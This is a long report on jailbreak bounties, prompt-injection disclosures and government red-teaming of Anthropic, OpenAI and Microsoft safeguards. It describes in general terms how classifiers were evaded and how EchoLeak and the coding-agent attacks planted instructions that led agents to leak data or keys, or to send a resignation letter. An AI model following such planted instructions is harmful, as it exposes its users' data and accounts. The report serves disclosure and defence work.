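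The first version had separate classifiers for prompts and answers, as in 2024. The second used an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. In the third, a low-compute classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a better one. The fourth, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway. For all four, Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions at half detail, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

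| Version | Queries by entrants | High-risk finds | Universal finds | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants took 27 hours on average to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the first version, and 100 hours to find the one against the exchange classifier. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth version without finding any. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how much Anthropic paid in total.

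The fall from four universal jailbreaks to none is weak evidence that the classifiers improved, because entrants sent far fewer queries to the last version. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average. If finds occur independently, entrants would have found none about a third of the time (e^−1.14 ≈ 0.32), even if the new classifiers were no better. The high-risk finds are somewhat stronger evidence, because at the first version's rate entrants would have made 3.7 of them on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

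Anthropic also changed the rules between versions, raising the top reward to $35,000, moving money from partial finds to universal jailbreaks, and giving entrants sample questions with their rubrics. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks easier to find or more worthwhile to look for, which makes the drop more impressive. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the new ones may have been harder. The later classifiers are probably stronger, though the improvement can't be measured from the bounties.

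Universal jailbreaks may also exist even when bounty participants find none. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty found some against the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### How a find becomes training data

Anthropic predicted in *Activating ASL-3 protections*, which introduced its third level of safety measures, that people would discover new jailbreaks and that it would have to improve its defences quickly. Entrants in the bounty agree that Anthropic may keep and use whatever they submit. The company doesn't describe what it did with any individual report, but its two papers explain the training in enough detail to show how a reported jailbreak can improve a classifier.

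Engineers first need to know why the jailbreak worked. If the cause was a bug in the surrounding software, like the extra 128 tokens in 2024, they correct the code without retraining anything. If the classifier failed to recognise the attack, they retrain it on many variants, as in Ines's case.

To make these training examples, Sharma and colleagues gave descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to a model without safety training and asked it to invent new attacks. They combined these attacks with many artificial forbidden questions, then translated and paraphrased the results to produce more examples. They treated harmless examples similarly. Otherwise, a classifier might learn that anything in a rare language or an odd format is dangerous. More data and more kinds of variation both made the classifiers better at catching attacks.

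After training the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many blocking thresholds and kept the ones that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. For longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the limit was a 0.5-percentage-point increase in the refusal rate.

Some users can still face more refusals than a low average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In a month-long trial, the fourth version in the table refused 0.05% of live traffic, or one request in 2,000. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals was lower.

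The last step is to attack the system again with material it has not trained on. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, which implies that other red-teamers' work was. The classifier then goes back to the bounty hunters, whose next successful report restarts the process.

Training a classifier on more examples doesn't always fix a flaw. Entrants beat the older classifiers by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. A classifier that sees only the answer can't reliably catch the second trick, however long it trains. Anthropic therefore built the exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, even though it cost 50% more to run until engineers found cheaper designs.

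These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Given this difference, attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

### OpenAI's prizes and unpublished results

OpenAI's first bounty for universal jailbreaks covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first entrant to get answers to all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and limited the test to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. The winning prompt also had to avoid triggering the app's moderation.

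On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, though still private, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The permanent programme fixes a problem with the earlier contests, which closed after a few months while the models stayed in use.

OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of entrants, hours worked, successful finds or payments for any of these programmes, and the company does not appear to have published these figures elsewhere. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI doubled the reward because nobody had won it, because someone had, or to keep up with Anthropic.

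### What OpenAI pays for other flaws

OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. The program is designed for harms that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets such as information about a model's reasoning, and ways around account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, rude replies and information that anyone could find with a search engine. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, put the top reward at $7,500, compared with a maximum of $100,000 for a security flaw.

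OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule saves OpenAI a lot of work, because an engineer who tries such an attack five times has about a 97% chance or better of seeing it succeed at least once, while Ines's jailbreak might take 59 attempts. But the rule is a poor measure of harm. An attack that works on only 5% of agents wouldn't qualify, yet if an attacker e-mailed it to 10,000 people whose agents read the message, it would hijack about 500 of those agents.

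*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection, though it notes that OpenAI's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks with a high impact if the finder can show they weren't flukes. By the essay's count, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, and the average recent payout was $250, the minimum. The most likely reason, according to the essay, is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the programme, or the company may be strict to save money. Because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejects, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

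Conventional security flaws can earn far more than jailbreaks. OpenAI had earlier raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000, as SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 it added bonuses for good reports and for repeat finders, which can raise the reward for an exceptional find to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, or "nearly $172,000", according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Few finders will get close to that, since an ordinary critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT earns at most $30,000 before bonuses.

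Three researchers at the security company Hacktron had earned much less for a break-in on 25 July 2026. They exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's help forum, together with a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, reached the company's internal code. To prove they had access, they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to the code. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500 on 1 September.

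This award looks small beside $50,000 for getting a chatbot to answer a few questions. OpenAI says its bounty explicitly excluded testing on the forum, so the award covered only the flaw on its own side. A company has good reason not to reward people for attacking a supplier's servers, but an attacker would have ignored the exclusion, and the sign-in mistake put OpenAI's own code at risk. Awards in these programmes seem to depend more on what a company has asked people to look for than on how much damage a flaw could do.

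When OpenAI raised its rewards in November, it promised to top up awards from the previous 30 days, but this came about a month too late for Hacktron. Three days after that news appeared, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

A person who wins a jailbreak bounty may never be able to publish a detailed account like the one the Hacktron researchers published seven weeks after their report.

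### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* allows participants to tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that neither agreement has a time limit or clearly allows a finder to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, as asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without being paid.

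The case for secrecy is strong while a jailbreak still works, as with any embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The test questions and rubrics also need to stay secret, because a checklist of key facts about a weapon is dangerous and a company can't reuse questions that everyone has seen.

Secrecy about a jailbreak is harder to justify after the company has fixed it. The company can argue that its fix may not stop every variant and that other companies' models may still be vulnerable. But the compromise that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose addresses both concerns by keeping exact prompts secret and letting finders warn the other companies.

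Anthropic's own disclosures suggest that it is safe to describe jailbreaks in general terms once they have been fixed. Within days, the company listed the most successful strategies from its public demonstration, and Cunningham and colleagues published illustrated examples of the attacks that had beaten the older classifiers. If Anthropic can safely publish such descriptions, the people who found the attacks could too, after a suitable delay. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no NDA and already lets finders tell other developers and publish at an agreed time.

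Anthropic has published a good deal of unflattering information, including the four universal jailbreaks and the ones that outside experts found later. But it chooses what to release and when, and participants who disagree with its account can't publish the evidence. The charge that NDAs hide results is therefore only partly right for Anthropic. It applies more to OpenAI, which appears to have published no results and doesn't allow its entrants to publish any.

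Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form through which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The claim that anyone who refuses the NDA has no safe way to report one is therefore too strong for Anthropic. Submitting the form doesn't seem to earn a reward, though, and most other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

### Who should grade the finds

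Anthropic pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI also judges its own contests. Critics think judging its own contests or bounties tempts a company to understate what people find (see the first section).

The published results contain no sign of cheating, but they show that the number of universal jailbreaks depends heavily on the judge and the definition. In the public demonstration, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic counted only one of their jailbreaks as universal. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, but their test required all ten. Cunningham and colleagues attribute to them a looser definition that requires only "a majority". At least nine of the 2024 reports would have met that definition if answers needed only half the detail, though none came close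 to meeting the strictest standard.

The grading software makes mistakes too. In the demonstration, it refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic reviewed its records and found that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. The company disclosed these errors itself and paid all four winners generously, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for excuses not to pay.

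One practical reason to keep grading in-house is that the grader needs answers from an unguarded model, which few companies would share with an outsider. But the independent expert whom critics want for appeals could work under an NDA too. A company could also publish how many reports it received, how many it rejected and on what grounds, without revealing any prompts. Anthropic shows entrants sample rubrics, which partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that nobody outside can see how the company grades.

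Strict terms may also weaken the tests by keeping skilled people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found largely critical reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News, where one user with a professional interest wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many people stay away. But when a bounty ends without a universal jailbreak, the result covers only the people who accepted its terms, which attackers don't have to do.

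## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is the victim. That makes it much more like an ordinary security flaw, and a company that rejects jailbreak reports may still accept reports of prompt injection, as OpenAI does in its public safety bounty.

In January 2025, Microsoft received a report of a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. The flaw, which its finders named EchoLeak, let an attacker steal a company's data by sending one e-mail to an employee, who didn't have to click on anything.

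### From report to public notice

Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, found the flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot operates and then told the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found more problems in May. It finished the repair that month, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* confirms, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official catalogue entry, gives 9 April as the date the identifier was reserved, two months before the entry became public.

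Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and Aim knew of none. But the attacker could use the e-mail to tell Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would probably not have noticed the attack. Microsoft can search its own servers for signs of an attack, but its customers mostly have to trust what it tells them.

### How the data got out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and adds to the prompt whatever looks relevant. Outsiders without access to Copilot can still send an e-mail that turns up in this search. The model then processes the outsider's text together with the company's private documents, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

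Microsoft had several defenses against such an attack. A classifier was supposed to catch e-mails containing instructions for an AI, but Aim worded its instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some. The browser would load content only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that passed requests on to other sites. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim combined these gaps so that the browser sent private data to an outside server as soon as it displayed Copilot's answer.

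The term "zero-click" is slightly imprecise, because in Ravia's account the attack starts only when the user asks a question that makes Copilot retrieve the malicious e-mail. Goldman instead describes Copilot as scanning e-mails in the background. The need for a question does little to limit the attack, since people who have Copilot ask it questions, and Aim found a way to make one e-mail turn up in answers on many subjects.

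The flaw came from a combination of features that an office assistant needs. It has to read private files to be useful, and it has to read mail from strangers because that is much of what people receive. It also has to display links and pictures. Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model still follows malicious instructions.

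### Why the fix took five months

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He said the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. This is only partly convincing, because Willison had already seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products, though in those the victim usually had to click a link. A better explanation may be that the leak passed through several systems, including Copilot's filters and a Microsoft Teams service, so one team probably could not have closed it alone.

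A 90-day deadline like Project Zero's would have expired by 1 May at the latest, before the repair was complete. Aim was probably right to wait, because Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to block the attack, so publishing early would have left them all exposed. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data had more reason to publish on time, since their trick was already circulating.

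Microsoft has said little about what it changed. In its statement to Goldman, it mentioned updated products and "additional defense-in-depth measures". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which leaves fewer ways for data to leak. Microsoft also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, which keeps those messages away from private data. Both changes were made on Microsoft's servers, where Copilot runs, so customers had nothing to install.

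### How Microsoft scored and catalogued it

Security teams rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which rates many flaws a second time, gave it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that an attack was easy, worked over the network, needed no account and no action by the user, and could expose a lot of confidential data.

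Microsoft recorded a "changed scope", meaning that a flaw in one component harms another with separate permissions, and NVD did not. Microsoft also recorded slight harm to the integrity of data, while NVD recorded none. Under the CVSS formula, changing only the scope raises NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the slight integrity harm raises it to 9.3. Microsoft's reading of the scope fits the flaw better, because someone outside the company could use an employee's permissions by sending an e-mail.

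The catalogue entry describes the flaw in one sentence, as "AI command injection" that an unauthorised attacker could use to disclose information over a network, and the field for the affected version is blank. Anyone who wanted to understand the flaw had to read Aim's account, which the entry did not link to until August.

EchoLeak's classification is also vague. The industry's list of weakness types includes one specifically for prompt injection, which CIRCL's *CWE-1427* places under command injection. Microsoft first classed EchoLeak as command injection, then moved it in February 2026 to the even broader class of injection, according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). A researcher who counts prompt injections by searching for the specific type would therefore miss EchoLeak.

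### When a flaw in an AI product gets a CVE

A few years earlier, EchoLeak would not have received a CVE identifier. These identifiers were mainly useful for telling customers what to patch, and customers don't patch a hosted service. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act. Critics objected to the resulting lack of disclosure. When the head of the security company Tenable complained about how Microsoft handled flaws in its cloud, Microsoft replied that it had fixed them and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*.

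Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024. Its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) promises a CVE for every critical cloud flaw, whether or not customers have to act. The CVE programme had just revised its rules in the same direction. Organisations that assign identifiers now "should" do so if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess the risk. EchoLeak's entry carries a tag for flaws in services that only the vendor can repair. Some practitioners doubted that CVEs for such flaws would help. The blogger avleonov asked what good a CVE does when the vendor has already fixed the problem for everyone.

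These rules cover how to handle hosted software, but they don't define what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. EchoLeak easily meets the CVE definition because it let private data leave the company, while Ines's jailbreak does not because it exposed nobody's data.

OpenAI likewise assigns CVEs to technical flaws in its products but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or ways around its usage policies. Its policy covers only flaws found outside its normal internal security work, so weaknesses its own testers find may never appear in the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA argues that giving a CVE to a model is usually wrong, because the vulnerabilities are in the applications and frameworks that load it.

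A working group of the CVE programme, set up in August 2024, has suggested separating prompt injections that merely get past a detector from those that cause a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the group thinks only the second kind can qualify for a CVE. Aim's complete attack path received one, but on this view its method of getting past Microsoft's classifier would not have qualified by itself. The group has since drafted a playbook for companies, and minutes of the CVE Board record the group's view that most problems are in the applications rather than the models.

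This rule is workable, but under it nobody records a method for getting past one company's injection detector until someone connects it to a leak. An earlier record would be useful because the same method may get past another company's detector.

### Closing the path or training the model

As far as outsiders can tell, Microsoft repaired EchoLeak in the software around the model. A developer can also train the model itself to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas web browser. The agent can open pages, click and type for the user.

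OpenAI first built an automated attacker, a language model that writes prompt injections. It trained this model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that they become more common. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft and try again. This gives it an advantage over real attackers, who don't see the agent's reasoning.

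In one attack it found, a planted e-mail told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and gave it to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025. It also used the attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

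OpenAI published no success rates from before or after this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Closing a path gives more certainty, because no wording of an e-mail can make a browser contact a server it is blocked from reaching. But engineers can close only the paths they know about. In October 2025, four months after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft catalogued another flaw that let outsiders obtain information through Copilot, this time in Word (GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025)). Many of the abilities that can leak data are also the reason people use a browser agent. An agent that can't send e-mail or open unfamiliar websites leaks less but is much less useful. As a compromise, OpenAI has its agent ask for confirmation before it sends an e-mail or buys something, and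 recommends that users stay logged out of sites the agent doesn't need.

Training can help against attack paths that nobody has thought of, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. If retraining cut an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.1%, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would still hijack about 10 of them, instead of 500. Attackers can also adapt. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and attacks adjusted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

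Neither approach changes the underlying weakness, which is that the model receives trusted instructions and strangers' text in the same stream. Reddy and Gujral propose labeling outside text and telling the model never to obey it. This works only as well as the model follows the labels, so it still depends on training. They also suggest keeping outside e-mails and internal documents in separate prompts. That is a real barrier, but it would stop Copilot from comparing a supplier's offer with the company's budget. Gruss thinks the lasting solution is a new design that keeps instructions and data apart, and that researchers are still working on one.

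### Three coding agents and no advisories

Microsoft eventually told the public about EchoLeak, but Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub handled a similar set of reports differently. Security engineer Aonan Guan, working partly with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that outsiders could hijack AI coding agents on GitHub, a site where people share and discuss code. The agents read comments and code changes submitted by strangers, and they could also access the digital keys to a project's code and paid AI services. An attacker could plant text that made an agent publish those keys where the attacker could copy them.

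Guan called the attack "Comment and Control" and published it on 15 April 2026. The details of the replies and payments below come from his post, reprinted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), and from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Company and tool | Payment | Reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
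| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, 9.4 out of 10, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | $500 | First a "known issue" it could not reproduce, later an "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

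None of the three issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to The Next Web. Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid in November. GitHub closed its report and reopened it only after Guan used the tool's own code to prove that its designers had meant to prevent such leaks. GitHub paid in March 2026.

The changes were also modest. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle with different wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix. He wanted the company to give the agent only the few tools it needs to review code, rather than forbid one command. Google gave its agent extra instructions but did not reduce its powers.

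Anthropic's $100 is low for a flaw it rated 9.4, slightly above Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, when it offers tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak. Its defence is that it never promised protection. In the documentation for *Claude Code Security Review*, Anthropic advises people to use the tool only on contributions they trust and to require approval before it runs on an outsider's work. GitHub also withholds keys by default when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so only projects that had loosened this setting were exposed in that way. These limits reduce the number of likely victims, but a security reviewer that is safe only for trusted code is an odd product, and some users will have missed the warning.

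### For and against silent fixes

The best argument for fixing a flaw silently is that customers have nothing to do. This argument is strongest for a hosted product like Copilot, but even there Microsoft no longer accepts it for critical flaws. Too many notices can also cause customers to miss the important ones, so Microsoft lets them filter out notices that require no action. If a fix is only partial, an advisory may draw attackers to a weakness that is still open, which is a reasonable worry for all three coding agents. The Next Web adds that companies have no settled framework for disclosing flaws of this kind.

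The first argument fails for the coding agents, because some customers had to act. Anthropic's suggested set-up fetches the newest version automatically, but careful programmers often lock a tool to one version so that it can't change without their knowledge, and they would have kept the vulnerable one. Automated scanners look for CVEs, so without one they would not have flagged the problem. A project whose keys had already leaked would also need to replace them, since updating the tool doesn't disable a stolen key. The CVE rules recommend an identifier whenever someone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk, and here users had to do both.

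Keeping a flaw quiet also prevents other developers from learning from it. Aim hoped that publishing EchoLeak would make companies with similar products "wake up". Guan found the same pattern in two more companies' tools after first finding it in Anthropic's. A public notice in November 2025 might have prompted Google and GitHub to check their own agents. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can publish a note when several vendors share a flaw, but only if someone reports the case to it.

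A company can fix a flaw quickly and still not acknowledge it. Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a flaw that let a downloaded project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. Its maker fixed the flaw within three days in August 2026 but then closed the report as merely informative, according to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026).

An advisory doesn't have to describe the attack, which weakens the concern that publishing one would help attackers. Anthropic could have named the affected versions and told users to restrict the tool and replace any exposed keys. Attackers could already study its fix in the tool's public code, while users who didn't follow the code had no notice that anything was wrong.

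## Reports from government testers to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–2026

Aim Labs spent about three months working out how Copilot operates before it reported EchoLeak. Government testers start with a large advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic explain their safeguards to them and let them attack versions that are never released to the public.

The testers work for UK AISI and CAISI, which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with both companies that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST announced at the time that the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. UK AISI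 has similar arrangements, and all of them are voluntary.

### What the testers receive

Both companies described the access they gave government testers on 12 September 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's post lists the access it gave UK AISI.

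| Access | Company | What it helps testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype safeguards | Both | Find flaws before release |
| Models with some or all protections removed | Both | Learn what a successful jailbreak could obtain |
| Internal policies on what to block | Both | Aim at likely gaps |
| Design documents and lists of known weaknesses | Anthropic | Avoid searching blindly |
| Classifier scores | Anthropic | See how close a failed attack came |
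| The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | OpenAI | See why a monitor missed an attack |
| Some filters and account bans switched off | OpenAI | Test one layer at a time |

The testers also talk to the engineers directly. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily contact with its testers during critical phases.

A tester who can see a classifier's score can change a prompt slightly, check whether the score moved in the right direction, and try again, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that the prompt failed.

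Switching off a layer saves even more work. Suppose an attack has to pass two classifiers, and each lets it through 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the attack passes both in 0.25% of attempts, and a tester needs 1,197 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With either classifier switched off, the tester needs only 59 attempts for the same chance of getting past the other. The tester can then tell the developer which classifier failed, which an outsider like Ines usually can't do. The developer still has to test the whole system, because real classifiers may miss the same attacks.

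### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent. CAISI's team used this access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product in July 2025.

CAISI found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT agent, using the agent itself to help find them. At first, other protections seemed to stop anyone from exploiting the flaws. The team then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

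OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. It doesn't say whether it repaired the two software flaws, made the agent harder to hijack, or both. Any of these repairs might have stopped the attack, so the quick fix doesn't mean OpenAI had solved agent hijacking.

Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, a delay that Aim blamed partly on the search for the right teams. The flaws CAISI reported to OpenAI may have been easier to fix, but CAISI had also been working with OpenAI for more than a year and already knew whom to tell.

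The case also shows how a developer can misjudge severity. CAISI's experts first thought nobody could exploit the two software flaws, so an analyst who received only those flaws might reasonably have closed the report. A company that sends software bugs to one team and prompt injections to another could easily miss an attack that combines the two.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks. It started with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. After each round, OpenAI patched what the testers had found, and the testers attacked again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, a safety report, records seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all.

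The testers' inside knowledge made these attacks easier to find, and OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have it. But a jailbreak that leaks is still dangerous, because other people may be able to use it without any special access.

The work continued until GPT-5's release in August and led to more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation until OpenAI changed it. OpenAI also kept a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and used them to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

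The system card also describes OpenAI's procedure for flaws found after release. A rapid remediation team checks that a jailbreak is reproducible, confirms that the monitoring missed it, patches the automated systems, updates the policy and the safety tests, and considers whether the model needs retraining. Besides taking reports, the team looks for jailbreaks on social media and in ordinary traffic.

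According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of the collaboration. Finding a universal attack now required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban a real attacker before the attack was ready.

In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch doubts that bans would work. OpenAI had tested part of this defence by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement system. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI can spot people who attack its safeguards openly, but not that it can stop them from returning under another name.

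AI Lab Watch also objects that because OpenAI fixed the flaws its testers had found, outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to find new ones. The only way to learn that is to have the testers attack the repaired system, as UK AISI did with later models.

### What Anthropic patched and what it redesigned

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found flaws before and after release. Anthropic gives five examples.

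| What the testers found | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Notes falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the content got past the classifiers | Patched the flaw |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured the safeguards |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised text |
| Universal jailbreaks broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
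| An automated system developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards |

Only the second finding led to a redesign, because Anthropic decided that blocking that one jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness open to similar attacks. The description of the redesign fits the exchange classifier, but Anthropic doesn't say what the new structure was or connect it to that classifier.

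The fifth finding makes narrow patches look less useful. If software can improve a weak jailbreak by trying one variation after another, it can probably also find a way around a patch by the same method. Anthropic says its improved detection now catches disguised content regardless of how it is encoded. That claim is hard to accept without test results, because an attacker can always invent another encoding.

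Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it received or how long any of the fixes took. It says bounties bring in many varied reports from a large pool of people, but it also wants government testers because a specialist team that keeps working on the same system can find subtler flaws.

### Universal cyber jailbreaks in 2026

In 2026, UK AISI's most serious published findings about OpenAI's safeguards concerned hacking. Before GPT-5.5's release in April, UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's system card for the model, *GPT-5.5*, says the company then updated its safeguards several times. But the version OpenAI gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

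OpenAI released the model anyway. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only the company's word that the model was safe, and that testing has limited value if a company doesn't have to listen to the testers. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust. OpenAI could also point to separate tests by outside experts, in which the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak those experts had found and verified. Those results are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show that OpenAI had fixed the jailbreak UK AISI found. Letting the finder test the fix is a basic step in coordinated disclosure, and OpenAI could have sent UK AISI a corrected version before the release.

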